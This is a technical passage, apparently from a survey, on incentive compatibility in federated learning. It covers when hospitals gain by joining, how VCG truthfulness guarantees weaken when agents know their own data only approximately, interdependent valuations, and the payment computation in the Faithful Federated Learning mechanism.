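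Exaggeration by every agent is always harmful in a large enough federation if the agents' means differ at all. Chakarov and colleagues conclude this only for means that differ enough, because their formula for the error under honest reporting omits a division by $N$. With the correction, that error approaches $v$ as the federation grows, while the equilibrium error approaches $v+v^2/v_0$. Part of the harm arises because agents multiply their samples instead of their gradients, which puts the server's average near 1.9 times the common mean. A common multiplier on gradients would cancel out.

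### When the bounds mislead an agent

An agent that compares upper bounds instead of actual risks can make the wrong choice. In the readmission example, this would make hospitals leave far too early. Suppose a hospital's true readmission rate is 0.20, and the other hospitals have a rate of 0.25 and 900 records between them. With $A=1.33$ and a distance of 0.10, the threshold $A/(2\Delta_k)$ is about 7 records. Correcting the constant in the local-learning bound, as this example requires, raises it to 27. Calculating the actual expected risks shows that joining is better for the hospital until it has 69 records. The bound adds four times the gap between the hospital's rate and the average rate, while the actual increase in risk is the square of that gap. For a gap of 0.05, the bound adds 0.20, but the actual increase is 0.0025.

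Distance between distributions can also be the wrong measure of whether agents benefit from pooling data. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, the distance is 2, the maximum. Yet both hospitals benefit from pooling their records if the same equation predicts readmission at every age.

For large models, the comparison can err in the opposite direction. Since $\Delta_k$ is at most 2, the threshold is never below $A/4$. The small image classifier with 21,840 parameters had $A\approx75{,}000$, so its threshold is at least about 19,000 records. Joining would therefore reduce the bound for a hospital with 10,000 records, even if it had no patients in common with anyone else. But both bounds would be far above the largest possible loss, so the hospital would learn nothing from comparing them.

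*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids part of this problem by also proving lower bounds that hold for any algorithm. It measures heterogeneity by $R^2$, the average squared distance between the agents' best models and a common centre. For smooth, strongly convex losses and datasets of similar size, federated averaging is optimal up to a constant factor if $R^2$ is below roughly one over the average number of records per agent. Above that level, training alone is optimal. This supports the claim that more data and greater differences favour leaving. But it is a worst-case result, and the constant factors could matter a great deal to a hospital near the threshold.

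An agent also has to judge how typical it is. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) considers hospitals that know how many records they have but not how far their means lie from everyone else's. It calculates their exact expected errors, averaged over the possible means. In one example, the hospitals' true means have variance 1, observations within a hospital have an average variance of 10, and three hospitals have 5, 5 and 25 records. If each hospital trains alone, the expected errors are 2, 2 and 0.40. If all three share one model, the errors are 1.55, 1.55 and 0.41, so the large hospital would rather leave.

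A hospital that relies on these averages can make the wrong choice. By the same formula, the large hospital would do better by joining if its mean were within 0.95 standard deviations of the population mean. If the means are normally distributed, about two thirds of hospitals that size would be wrong to leave. A small hospital would do better alone if its mean were more than 1.27 standard deviations away, so about a fifth of small hospitals would be wrong to join. Published demographic statistics might help a hospital tell which side of the threshold it is on, but only if they cover whatever makes its patients unusual.

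A more direct approach is to train both models and compare them on fresh records, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues suggest for prediction problems. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (2026) similarly uses an independent audit sample to measure each agent's gain. Such comparisons require no knowledge of the other agents' distributions, but detecting small differences takes many records. In the readmission example, a hospital would need about 1,000 held-out patients for the difference of 0.0025 between predicting 0.15 and 0.20 to be twice its standard error. The hospital would also need access to the shared model before deciding whether to use it.

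*FedRSPO+* (2026) provides some evidence of how often agents would do better alone. It trained prediction models for 19 areas of the PJM electricity grid in the United States and scored them by the quality of the decisions they led to. With 60 days of local data, the shared model was better than the local one for 18 of the 19 areas. This fits the view that leaving would appeal to only a minority of agents, but it is a single experiment with little local data.

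An agent can also prefer its own model because its data are easy to predict. *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020) found that participants with accurate local models did not benefit from the basic federated model. Some of them wrote short, repetitive sentences unlike anyone else's, so a local model could predict their next word well. Counting their records would not have shown that they were likely to leave.

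## Why exact truthfulness guarantees fail when agents know themselves only approximately

Under the VCG mechanism, an agent that exaggerates its gradients pays more than it gains. But the proof assumes that each agent knows its own loss function. An agent such as a hospital has only a sample from its local data distribution, so it can only estimate that function. It can follow the rules exactly and later find that a different report would have left it better off.

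### The premises of the VCG argument

The proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy has five premises:

1. The agent minimises its loss plus its payment.
2. The agent knows the loss function it wants to minimise.
3. That loss function does not depend on what other agents know.
4. The agent's report cannot change the benchmark in its payment, which is the lowest loss the others could have had without it.
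5. The server chooses the model that minimises the weighted sum of the reported losses.

Premise 2 fails because an agent can compute its empirical risk $F_k$ but wants to minimise its expected risk $E_k$. Premise 3 fails if the hospitals' patients have something in common, because one hospital's records can then change another's estimate of its own $E_k$. The other premises are less of a problem, at least for simple models such as ridge regression, where the server can find the exact minimum.

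Because agents do not know their own distributions, Zhang and colleagues aim only for properties that hold approximately and with high probability.

### A truthful report that turns out to be wrong

Suppose three equally weighted hospitals want to predict how many days longer than the national average their patients stay. The model is a single number $w$, and the loss is squared error. The hospitals' sample means are 0, 0 and 3. Hospital $k$, with sample mean $m_k$, has empirical risk $(w-m_k)^2$, up to a constant that does not affect any choice.

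If all three hospitals are honest, the server chooses $w=1$. Without hospital 3, it would have chosen $w=0$, and the other two would have had no loss. At $w=1$ the other two each lose 1, so hospital 3 pays the server 2. Measured on its own records, hospital 3 has a loss of 4, which makes its total 6 with the payment, and no other report would give it a lower total.

But the true mean of hospital 3's patients may not be 3. The table shows the hospital's expected loss plus payment for three reports and three possible true means.

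| Hospital 3 reports | Model | Payment to the server | Total if the true mean is 2 | Total if it is 3 | Total if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2.67 | 6.33 | 12.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3.56 | 4.00 | 6.33 | 10.67 |

If the true mean is 2, reporting 2 would have been better than reporting 3 by 1/3. This difference is the hospital's regret, the amount it could have saved if it had known its true mean $\mu_k$. With $K$ equally weighted agents and squared loss, the regret from reporting the sample mean is

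$$\frac{(m_k-\mu_k)^2}{K}.$$

The agent's total is $K$ times the squared distance between the model and the model that reporting $\mu_k$ would have produced, plus a constant. Reporting $m_k$ instead moves the model by $(m_k-\mu_k)/K$. Squaring the length of this shift and multiplying by $K$ gives the formula, which does not depend on the other agents' reports.

If the weights are unequal, $p_k$ replaces $1/K$. A hospital with more records estimates its mean more accurately but also has more weight, so its mistakes move the model further. When weights are proportional to sample counts, the two effects cancel and the average regret is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance among the hospital's patients and $n$ is the number of records in the whole federation. For a readmission rate of 0.20 and 1,000 records in total, this regret is only 0.00016.

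### Regret and the incentive to deviate

This kind of regret does not necessarily tempt a hospital to lie. Hospital 3 has a sample mean of 3, and its true mean could be 4 as easily as 2. If it reports 2, it gains 1/3 in one case and loses 1 in the other. With no other information about its patients, it cannot expect to gain from reporting anything other than 3.

Side information changes this. Suppose earlier studies give hospital 3 a prior for its mean that is centred on 1, with a variance equal to the sampling variance of its own average. By Bayes' rule its best estimate is halfway between 1 and 3, which is 2. If $v$ is the variance that remains after this update, a report of $r$ has an expected regret of

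$$\frac{(r-2)^2+v}{3}.$$

Reporting 2 instead of 3 reduces this by 1/3. The hospital cannot avoid the remaining $v/3$ of regret without knowing its true mean. An agent's incentive slack is the most it can expect to gain by departing from the protocol. In this example the slack is 1/3 with the prior and zero without it, although there is regret in both cases.

This deviation does no harm if hospital 3's prior is sound. VCG payments make each agent bear the weighted loss of the whole group, so the hospital's report of 2 leads to a better model for the group's future patients on average. Truthfulness fails here because the server asks for the loss on the raw records. If the server instead asked for the loss the hospital expects given everything it knows, honesty would again be a dominant strategy.

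*Mechanism Design with Approximate Valuations* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2011) makes the same point about auctions, where a bidder that knows the probability distribution of its own value can bid as if the value were exactly its expectation. So for a hospital with a prior, not knowing $E_k$ does not by itself break the VCG argument. But the server would have trouble enforcing the new instruction in practice. At model $w$, the hospital would send a gradient of $2(w-2)$ where its records alone give $2(w-3)$, and the server cannot tell an honest adjustment from a manipulation.

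### Uncertainty without probabilities

Truthfulness guarantees weaken much more when an agent has only a set of possibilities and no probabilities over them. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2015), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, study this case for auctions of identical items. A bidder might be in this position if it hires several experts who disagree and trusts that at least one is right but doesn't know which.

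They assume that a bidder knows only a set of candidate values that contains its true value. The bidder prefers one outcome to another only if it is at least as good for every value in the set and better for some. A bidder may therefore be unable to rank two bids. Suppose it knows that an item is worth between 90 and 110 to it, and that a rival bids 100. If it bids 95, it may miss an item worth 110. If it bids 105, it may pay 100 for an item worth 90. Every bid is wrong for some value and some rival bid, so the second-price auction (the Vickrey mechanism for one item) no longer has a dominant strategy.

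Chiesa and colleagues prove that letting bidders report their whole range instead of a single number does not help. Their definition of truthfulness requires that reporting the true candidate set be at least as good as any other report, for every value in the set and whatever the others report. For a single item, the core of the proof is a comparison, such as between a bidder that reports the range 1 to 3 and one that reports 2 to 4, with the other bidders' reports held fixed.

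1. Let the first report give a winning probability of $a$ and an expected price of $b$, and let the second give $a'$ and $b'$.
2. If the bidder's true range is 1 to 3, honesty requires $av-b\ge a'v-b'$ for every value $v$ between 1 and 3.
3. If its true range is 2 to 4, honesty requires $a'v-b'\ge av-b$ for every $v$ between 2 and 4.
4. Both inequalities apply between 2 and 3, so the two sides must be equal there. Two straight lines that agree at more than one point are identical, so $a=a'$ and $b=b'$.

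The two reports therefore have the same effect. By the same reasoning, reporting 2–4 has the same effect as reporting 3–5, and so on along any chain of overlapping ranges. Suppose there are ten bidders, and the possible ranges are 0–2, 1–3, 2–4 and so on up to 1,000–1,002. If everyone reports 0–2, at least one bidder has no more than a 10% chance of winning. That bidder's chance stays the same if it reports 1,000–1,002 while the others still report 0–2. The item is then worth at least 1,000 to this bidder, but the expected value to whoever wins it is at most 102.

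Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2018), in *Knightian Auctions*, turn this into a general bound. They measure a bidder's uncertainty by $\delta$, the difference between its highest and lowest candidate values divided by their sum. If values are whole numbers up to $B$, no dominant-strategy mechanism with $n$ bidders can guarantee a fraction of the maximum welfare greater than

$$\frac1n+\frac{\lfloor(3-\delta)/2\delta\rfloor+1}{B}.$$

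Welfare here is the winner's true value. With ten bidders, $\delta=0.10$ and $B=10{,}000$, the limit is 10.15%, while giving the item to a random bidder guarantees 10%.

The result depends on overlapping ranges. In their analysis of the Vickrey mechanism, Chiesa and colleagues give an example in which every possible range is a third of a unit wide and no two overlap. Each bidder can then report the bottom of its range as a dominant strategy, and a second-price auction always selects the right winner. For hospitals, the possible ranges probably do overlap. A hospital where 15 of 100 patients were readmitted has a 95% confidence interval for its readmission rate of roughly 0.08 to 0.22, and one more readmission would shift that interval only slightly.

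### From auctions to shared models

Chiesa and colleagues prove their theorem only for auctions, but the four-step argument requires only that an agent's payoff be linear in whatever the agent is uncertain about. Here the agent is uncertain about its local distribution, and its expected risk is linear in that distribution. For example, a readmission model $w$ has expected risk $w^2-2wq+q$ when the true rate is $q$, which is linear in $q$ for fixed $w$.

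Suppose that reporting the interval 0.10–0.20 leads to model $w$ and payment $\pi$, while reporting 0.15–0.25 leads to $w'$ and $\pi'$. For honesty to be optimal in both cases, the hospital's totals must be equal for every rate the intervals share:

$$w^2-2wq+\pi=w'^2-2w'q+\pi'\qquad\text{for all } q \text{ from } 0.15 \text{ to } 0.20.$$

Both sides are linear in $q$, so $w=w'$ and $\pi=\pi'$. If overlapping intervals can occur anywhere between 0 and 1, no hospital's report can affect the model. The server would have to fix $w$ in advance and ignore the data. If it used randomness, it would have to fix the average of $w$.

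For a model with many parameters, the shared set of distributions must be rich enough to replace the shared interval. If it varies in every direction, two reports can lead to different models only if the models' losses differ by the same constant on every patient. All agents would rank such models identically, so the server could not use the choice to serve one hospital better than another.

An agent can escape this result by adopting a decision rule. For example, a bidder who judges every outcome by its worst case can again rank all outcomes. In an example from Chiesa and colleagues, such a bidder, whose value could be 4, 7 or 21, has a dominant strategy of bidding 4. A hospital that guards against the worst case could report its highest possible expected risk for each model. The VCG proof then applies to the worst-case losses, but the server minimises those losses rather than the losses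 on actual patients.

### What undominated reports still guarantee

An agent without a dominant strategy can still rule out bad reports. A report is dominated if another report does at least as well for every candidate value and every choice by the other agents, and does better in at least one case. It seems safe to assume that agents avoid dominated reports.

Chiesa and colleagues show that in the Vickrey mechanism, the undominated bids for each item are exactly those between the bidder's lowest and highest candidate values. If those two values are at most $\delta$ apart and there are $m$ identical items, welfare is at most $2m\delta$ below the maximum. With ten items and ranges \$100 wide, the loss is at most \$2,000. The factor of two arises because the winner may bid too high while a loser bids too low. Suppose one bidder's value is 90 or 100, another's is 100 or 110, and both bid 100.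 If the first bidder wins the tie, they may value the item at only 90 while the other values it at 110. No mechanism with finitely many strategies can do much better in the worst case when there are many bidders.

The single-item results, with $\delta$ as a proportion, show how much welfare is lost by requiring dominant strategies. The table uses the formulas from Chiesa and colleagues to give the share of the maximum welfare that each kind of mechanism can guarantee with ten bidders when the highest possible value is very large.

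| Uncertainty $\delta$ | Best mechanism with dominant strategies | Second-price auction, undominated bids | Best randomised mechanism, undominated bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 10% | 82% | 84% |
| 0.10 | about 10% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.25 | about 10% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.50 | about 10% | 11% | 20% |

The auctioneer must know $\delta$ to use the randomised mechanism. The advantage of undominated bids almost disappears when bidders know very little. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that $\delta$ could easily exceed 0.5 for a firm bidding on a 25-year licence to make solar panels, because the licence's value depends on research the firm has not done yet.

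Shared models with squared loss do better. In the readmission example with VCG payments, a hospital that reports $r$ when its true rate is $q$ has regret $p_k(r-q)^2$. Any report outside the hospital's interval is worse than the nearest endpoint for every possible $q$, and every report inside it is best for some possible $q$, so the undominated reports are again those inside the interval. If every interval is at most $\delta$ wide, the server's model is within $\delta$ of the best one, and the weighted average expected risk is at most $\delta^2$ above its minimum, or 0.01 for intervals 0.10 wide. If the server instead fixed $w=0.5$ in advance to obtain dominant strategies, the risk could be up to 0.25 above its minimum.

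#### Decisions that depend on one number

*Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) extends the positive result beyond auctions. In a single-parameter domain, each agent gets the same value from every outcome in a publicly known set and nothing from any other outcome. Building a bridge is an example, since what the bridge is worth to each resident describes that resident's preferences. The result covers mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy for agents who know their values, and every lie is strictly worse than honesty against some reports by the others. When agents are uncertain of their values, any undominated report still lies within the agent's range. For a public project with $n$ participants, the VCG mechanism therefore loses at most $2n\delta$ in welfare.

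A federation deciding whether to train one given model would fit this description if each hospital assigned zero value to not training it. Choosing among many models does not fit, because a hospital's loss varies from one model to the next. The losses vary even in the readmission example, where a single unknown number determines all of them, so the theorem does not cover the squared-loss result above.

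#### When small errors accumulate

When many outcomes are possible, avoiding dominated reports may guarantee very little. *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) considers auctions of $m$ different items in which bidders can name a separate price for every bundle. It constructs a case with two bidders in which VCG loses at least $(2^m-3)\delta$, or $1{,}021\delta$ with ten items, even though both bids are undominated.

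In their construction, one bidder knows that every bundle is worth between $x-\delta/2$ and $x+\delta/2$. It orders the bundles from smallest to largest and bids $x$ for the first, $x+\delta$ for the second, and $\delta$ more for each one after that. The last bid is far above any possible value. But VCG outcomes depend on differences between bids, and a difference of $\delta$ between neighbouring bundles could be correct. If the bidder reduced one of these differences, it would do worse for some candidate values and some bids by the other bidder. So no other bid is always at least as good.

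A federation choosing among many models could have a similar problem if a hospital were uncertain about each model's loss separately. Usually these uncertainties are linked, because one local distribution determines all the losses. In the readmission example, this link keeps undominated reports inside the interval. It is unclear how much the link restricts reports for neural networks, whose losses depend on the distribution in a far more complicated way.

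#### Minimising the largest regret

Agents can avoid the extreme bids by choosing the bid with the smallest maximum regret. *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) defines a bid's maximum regret as the largest amount by which another bid could have done better, over all candidate values and all bids by the others. In a combinatorial VCG auction, bidding the midpoint of the range for every bundle keeps this regret to at most $\delta$. With $n$ bidders and $m$ items, VCG loses at most $2\min\{n,m\}\delta$ in welfare if all bidders minimise their maximum regret without randomising. The same bound holds if bidders first discard dominated bids and use regret only to choose among the rest.

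The midpoint argument also applies outside auctions. Suppose an agent in a federation reports a loss function $R$ that is within $\delta/2$ of its expected risk $E_k$ at every model. Let $w_1$ be the model the server would have chosen if the agent had reported $E_k$, $w_2$ the model it chooses given $R$, and $T(w)$ the agent's VCG payment at model $w$.

1. The server minimises the reported total, so $R(w_2)+T(w_2)\le R(w_1)+T(w_1)$.
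2. Replacing $R$ with $E_k$ changes each side by at most $\delta/2$.
3. The agent's true total at $w_2$ is therefore at most $\delta$ higher than at $w_1$.

Since reporting $E_k$ exactly would have been optimal, the agent's regret is at most $\delta$. This bound limits what the agent could gain from any deviation, although it does not make honesty a dominant strategy. It holds for any kind of model if the server can find the minimum. An agent can report its empirical risk $F_k$ if it has enough records for $F_k$ to be close to $E_k$ at every model.

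The bound can be very loose. In the readmission example, where the observed rate is 0.15 and the true rate is 0.20, $F_k$ and $E_k$ differ by up to 0.05 for models between 0 and 1, so the bound on regret is 0.10. The actual regret for a hospital with a weight of 0.10 is 0.00025.

### When other agents' data change what an agent wants

All of these results assume that an agent is uncertain only about itself, and that other agents' reports can't reduce this uncertainty. But a hospital with few records may learn a lot about its own patients from other hospitals. Economists call preferences interdependent when they depend on other participants' information.

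VCG payments can then fail even when the hospital has a prior. Take two equally weighted hospitals whose means vary around an unknown common mean. In the earlier example of this kind, each hospital's best estimate of its own mean was 0.625 times its own sample average plus 0.125 times the other's. Suppose the server asks for the sample averages, calculates both estimates, and chooses the model halfway between them. It then charges each hospital the estimated harm to the other, which is the squared distance between the model and the other's estimated mean. If the reports are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model and hospital 1's payment are

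$$w=0.375(r_1+r_2),\qquad \pi_1=0.0625(r_1-r_2)^2.$$

When hospital 1 raises its report, it raises both the model and the server's estimate of hospital 2's mean, so the server underestimates the harm to hospital 2. If hospital 1 has a sample average of 3, it expects hospital 2's to be 1. Its best report is then about 3.31, which lowers its expected total by about 0.019 compared with honest reporting. Hospital 1 benefits from misreporting even if hospital 2 is honest, so the mechanism is not Nash incentive compatible either.

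In this example, if the payment is raised by half, to $0.09375(r_1-r_2)^2$, each hospital does best by reporting its true average as long as the other does too. However, the server has to know the prior to calculate this payment. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove a general version of this result for a finite number of alternatives. Suitable payments exist if each agent's information is a single number and ranking the alternatives by how much that information affects the agent's own payoff gives the same order as ranking them by how much it affects everyone's total payoff.

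Even so, an agent would have to trust the others to be honest. Chung and Ely (2019) note in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that generalised Vickrey auctions for interdependent values usually do not give bidders dominant strategies. These auctions can also have many inefficient equilibria.

#### Information with several dimensions

A single number can't capture all the information in a hospital's records, and this creates a harder problem. Suppose the server has to choose between models A and B. Hospital 1 has evidence that A would benefit its own patients by $s_A$ and that B would benefit them by $s_B$. Model B would also benefit hospital 2's patients by $s_B$, while A would not benefit them at all.

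| Hospital 1's evidence | Hospital 1's preference | Total benefit of A | Total benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_A=3,\ s_B=1$ | A by 2 | 3 | 2 |
| $s_A=5,\ s_B=3$ | A by 2 | 5 | 6 |

Hospital 1 prefers A by the same amount in both cases, so no payment can give it a reason to reveal which case it is in, even though A is better for the group in the first case and B is better in the second.

In the 1999 working-paper version, Jehiel and Moldovanu derive the condition for avoiding this conflict. For any two alternatives that could each be chosen, the agent's information must have the same relative effect on the agent's own payoff as on the total payoff. In the table, the ratio between A and B is 1 to 1 for hospital 1 but 1 to 2 for the group. The condition holds if nobody else cares about the agent's information, or if the information affects everyone equally. Otherwise it holds only by exact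 coincidence. They also prove impossibility when an agent's information matters for the right decision but not for the agent's own payoff, as when a hospital that has closed its maternity ward still holds maternity records.

These theorems cover social decisions in general, so they apply to a choice among a finite number of models. They rule out Nash incentive compatibility as well as dominant strategies, even when the budget does not have to balance. But they assume that the agents' information is statistically independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their "most seriously restrictive assumption". In federated learning, one hospital can usually learn from another because their data are correlated through something they share, such as a common mean. The theorems therefore do not cover the most natural case of interdependence among hospitals.

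#### Using the correlation between agents

*Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) shows how correlation can help. In the first stage, agents report what they know about a shared unknown. The mechanism publishes the updated probabilities, and each agent uses them to work out its own preferences. Those preferences no longer depend on anything the other agents know, so the second stage can use an ordinary VCG mechanism.

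Agents might lie in the first stage to influence the second. McLean and Postlewaite prevent this with a small reward. In their example, three agents each receive a signal about which of two equally likely states is true, and an agent earns the reward if its report is in the majority. If signals are right 90% of the time and the other two agents are honest, an agent is in the majority with probability 0.91 if it tells the truth and 0.27 if it lies. The reward can be small if each agent is informationally small, meaning it is unlikely to change the published probabilities much. A hospital with 100 of a federation's 10,000 records might qualify, but one with half the records probably would not.

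To apply this to a federation, the server would need a model of how the hospitals' distributions are related. McLean and Postlewaite also assume a finite number of states and signals, and their agents know the joint probabilities. A hospital with only a confidence interval does not know them.

#### Paying after the results are known

Another solution is to delay the payments. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows that an efficient mechanism exists if agents observe their own payoffs from the decision before the final payments are made. This avoids the impossibility theorem for independent information, which implicitly assumes that agents cannot observe their payoffs by then.

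In the two-hospital example, the server would choose the model, wait until both hospitals had used it on new patients, and charge hospital 1 for hospital 2's measured loss. Exaggerating its report would no longer reduce the harm hospital 1 has to pay for. Hospital 1's expected total, its own loss plus the charge, would equal the true expected loss of both hospitals combined, which is lowest if it reports honestly. The hospitals would not have to know their distributions in advance, because the average loss on new patients is an unbiased estimate of expected risk.

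Hospital 2 has to report its loss truthfully, but its report affects only hospital 1's payment, so it gains nothing from either lying or being honest. If the hospitals compete, it would have a reason to overstate the loss. The hospitals may also not want to participate. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give an example with one buyer and one seller in which a two-stage mechanism of this kind is efficient and truthful but never guarantees that both want to trade.

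#### Agents who can only hide data

*Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies interdependent values directly to joint training. Firms pool data through a platform that can give different firms models of different quality. One firm's data improve the others' models, and a firm may lose customers when its competitors' models improve. The paper does not use Mezzetti's approach, because its agents report only their data, not the payoffs they observe afterwards.

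Instead, they restrict what agents can do. The platform verifies the amount of useful data in each submission, so a firm can hide data but cannot pretend to have more than it does. The platform then charges each firm everything it appears to gain by taking part. Hiding data raises this charge because the firm appears to gain more. Suppose a firm's profit equals the accuracy of its model. The firm could reach 0.70 alone, and the platform gives it a model with an accuracy of 0.90, so it pays 0.20 and is left with 0.70. If it hides some data and appears able to reach only 0.60 alone, it pays 0.30 for the same model and is left with 0.60.

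Chen and colleagues prove that this payment makes honesty optimal for a firm when the others are honest, as long as the firm's profit is the sum of a part that rises with its own model's quality and a part that depends on its competitors' models. The payment also raises as much revenue as possible without driving firms away, so it leaves each firm exactly as well off as if it had refused to join.

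But the firms in that setting know how much useful data they have and what a model of any given quality is worth to them. Quality there depends only on the amount of data and is the same for every firm that uses the model. A hospital with unusual patients may not know how well a model will work for them, and checking the size of its dataset would not reveal this.

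## Truthfulness with high probability: the Faithful Federated Learning mechanism

A hospital that does not know which model suits its patients can still compute gradients on its own records. In the Faithful Federated Learning (FFL) mechanism of Zhang and colleagues, the server asks agents only for these gradients and charges each agent approximately the VCG payment. This weakens the guarantee, so honesty is only approximately optimal, and only with high probability.

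Computing VCG payments directly takes a lot of computation. *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (2013) explains that it requires finding the best decision once for the whole group and once more with each agent left out in turn. For $K$ hospitals that means $K+1$ training runs, and FFL shortens the $K$ extra ones.

### Computing payments from gradients

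Training works as in FedSGD. After $T_1$ rounds, the server has a model $w^*$ close to the exact optimum $w^o$. Then, for each agent $k$, the server briefly retrains the model without it:

1. The server starts from $w_{-k}=w^*$ and sets agent $k$'s payment $\pi_k$ to zero.
2. It sends $w_{-k}$ to all agents except $k$, and each returns its gradient at that model.
3. The server computes the weighted sum $g=\sum_{j\neq k}p_j\nabla F_j(w_{-k})$ and moves the model to $w_{-k}-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
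4. It adds $\frac{\eta}{p_k}\lVert g\rVert^2$ to $\pi_k$.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 at least $T_2$ times, and for as long as $\lVert g\rVert^2/2\mu$ exceeds $p_k\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the payment error the server tolerates.

Agent $k$ pays $\pi_k$ to the server, and everybody uses $w^*$. The retrained models are used only to set payments. Step 4 of the printed algorithm has the opposite sign, which would make the server pay the agents, but the proof of budget balance uses the sign given here.

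A small step $-\eta g$ lowers a function with gradient $g$ by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$. Step 4 therefore records how much the other agents' weighted loss has just fallen, divided by $p_k$. Over the whole retraining, these amounts add up to the difference between the others' loss at $w^*$ and their lowest possible loss without agent $k$, which is the VCG payment.

In the earlier example of three hospitals with sample means 0, 0 and 3, hospital 3's exact VCG payment is 2. Retraining without hospital 3 starts at $w=1$ and moves towards 0. With a step size of $1/6$, the first three rounds add 0.89, 0.54 and 0.33 to the estimated payment. The total is 2.07 after five rounds and converges to 2.25. This is above the exact payment because each round uses the slope at the start of its step, where it is steepest. With steps a tenth as long, the total converges to 2.02.

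No agent has to report its loss function, and agent $k$ has no part in computing its own payment. But gradients can still reveal a lot. In this example, hospital $k$'s gradient is $2(w-m_k)$, so a single message reveals its sample mean $m_k$.

### Payment error and extra work

Let $L_g$ be the greatest curvature of the loss, and let $L_f$ be the length of the largest gradient that any agent's empirical risk has at the models involved. Zhang and colleagues give the bound

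$$\lvert\pi_k-\pi_k^{\mathrm{VCG}}\rvert\le\frac{1-p_k}{p_k}L_gL_f^2(T_2+1)\eta^2.$$

They present this bound as the whole distance from the VCG payment, but it covers only the overshoot. If $T_2$ is fixed and the step size is close to zero, the bound is close to zero, yet the retrained model hardly moves and agent $k$ pays almost nothing. The stopping rule in step 5 limits the error from too little retraining. Because the loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$, a small $g$ means that the others' loss can't fall much further.

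The extra work stays small because one agent among many has little influence. With equal weights, removing one agent moves the optimum by at most $L_f/\mu K$. The payment is small for the same reason:

1. At $w^o$, the weighted gradients of all agents sum to zero, so the others' gradients sum to $-p_k\nabla F_k(w^o)$, which has a length of at most $L_f/K$.
2. The others' weighted loss has a curvature of at least $\mu(K-1)/K$, so it can fall by at most $L_f^2/2\mu K(K-1)$.
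3. Dividing by $p_k=1/K$ gives a VCG payment of at most $L_f^2/2\mu(K-1)$.

If one hospital's sample mean is 3 days from that of all the others, it pays 2 in a federation of three, 0.09 in a federation of 100 and 0.009 in a federation of 1,000. Once the payment is below $\epsilon$, the server can set $T_2=0$ and skip the retraining. The stopping rule still protects the server against an agent that exaggerates heavily, because such an agent pulls $w^*$ away from the others' optimum. This makes $g$ large, so the server keeps retraining and the agent pays for the shift.

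For a fixed $\epsilon$, the total number of retraining rounds across all agents therefore stays bounded as $K$ grows. The number of rounds in the training phase is proportional to $\log K$, because a larger federation needs a more precise $w^*$.

However, the paper's formula for $T_2$ is too optimistic. Its convergence proof sums the others' gradients, while the algorithm averages them. With averaging, the prescribed step size of $1/KL_g$ may close only about $\mu/KL_g$ of the remaining distance per round. A step size of $1/L_g$ is faster, but with squared loss and many agents it nearly doubles every payment. The work is still bounded, because the payments shrink as $K$ grows.

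### What (ε, δ)-faithfulness means

Zhang and colleagues call a mechanism $(\tilde\epsilon,\tilde\delta)$-faithful if, for every agent $k$,

$$\Pr\Big\{\mathbb E[J_k(s_k,s_{-k})]-\min_{A_k}\mathbb E[J_k(A_k,s_{-k})]\le\tilde\epsilon\Big\}\ge1-\tilde\delta.$$

- $J_k$ is agent $k$'s loss plus its payment.
- $s_k$ is the prescribed behaviour, which is to return the true gradient in every round of training and retraining. $s_{-k}$ means that all the other agents do this too.
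- $A_k$ is any other way of choosing reports. The minimum selects the one that would have worked out best.
- $\mathbb E$ is an expectation. The proof uses it to replace losses on the records with expected risks, so what counts is how the model performs on future patients.
- $\Pr$ is best read as the probability over the random draw of the agents' records, and $\tilde\delta$ is the chance of drawing records so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.
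- $\tilde\epsilon$ is the incentive slack.

The definition assumes that the other agents are honest, so it is an approximate form of Nash incentive compatibility. The paper, however, treats faithfulness as another name for strategyproofness. In the classical VCG mechanism, honesty is best even if others lie, because a liar still submits a single loss function. In FFL, another agent could send gradients of one function during training and of a different one during retraining. Agent $k$'s payment would then no longer match the harm $k$ causes under any single loss function that the other agent could have reported.

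With equal weights and suitable step sizes, Zhang and colleagues prove that FFL is $(\tilde\epsilon,\tilde\delta)$-faithful with $\tilde\epsilon=2\epsilon+K\Phi(\tilde\delta)$, where

$$\Phi(\delta)=\sum_j\frac{p_j^2}{n_j}\frac{L_\ell^2d\log(2d/\delta)}{2\mu}+\frac{2L_g}{\mu}\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L_g}\Big)^{T_1}\big(F(w_0)-F(w^o)\big)$$

and $w_0$ is the model at the start of training. $\Phi$ limits how far the shared model's expected risk, averaged over the federation, can lie above the minimum. The factor $K$ appears because VCG payments make an agent with weight $1/K$ bear $K$ times the weighted average loss. One $\epsilon$ allows for overcharging an honest agent, and the other allows for stopping the retraining too early after an agent has deviated.

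### The size of the slack

Suppose each of the $K$ agents has $n_k$ records. Then $\sum_jp_j^2/n_j$ consists of $K$ terms of $1/K^2n_k$ and equals $1/Kn_k$. Multiplying by $K$ removes the number of agents:

$$K\Phi(\delta)=\frac{L_\ell^2d\log(2d/\delta)}{2\mu n_k}+\text{optimisation term}.$$

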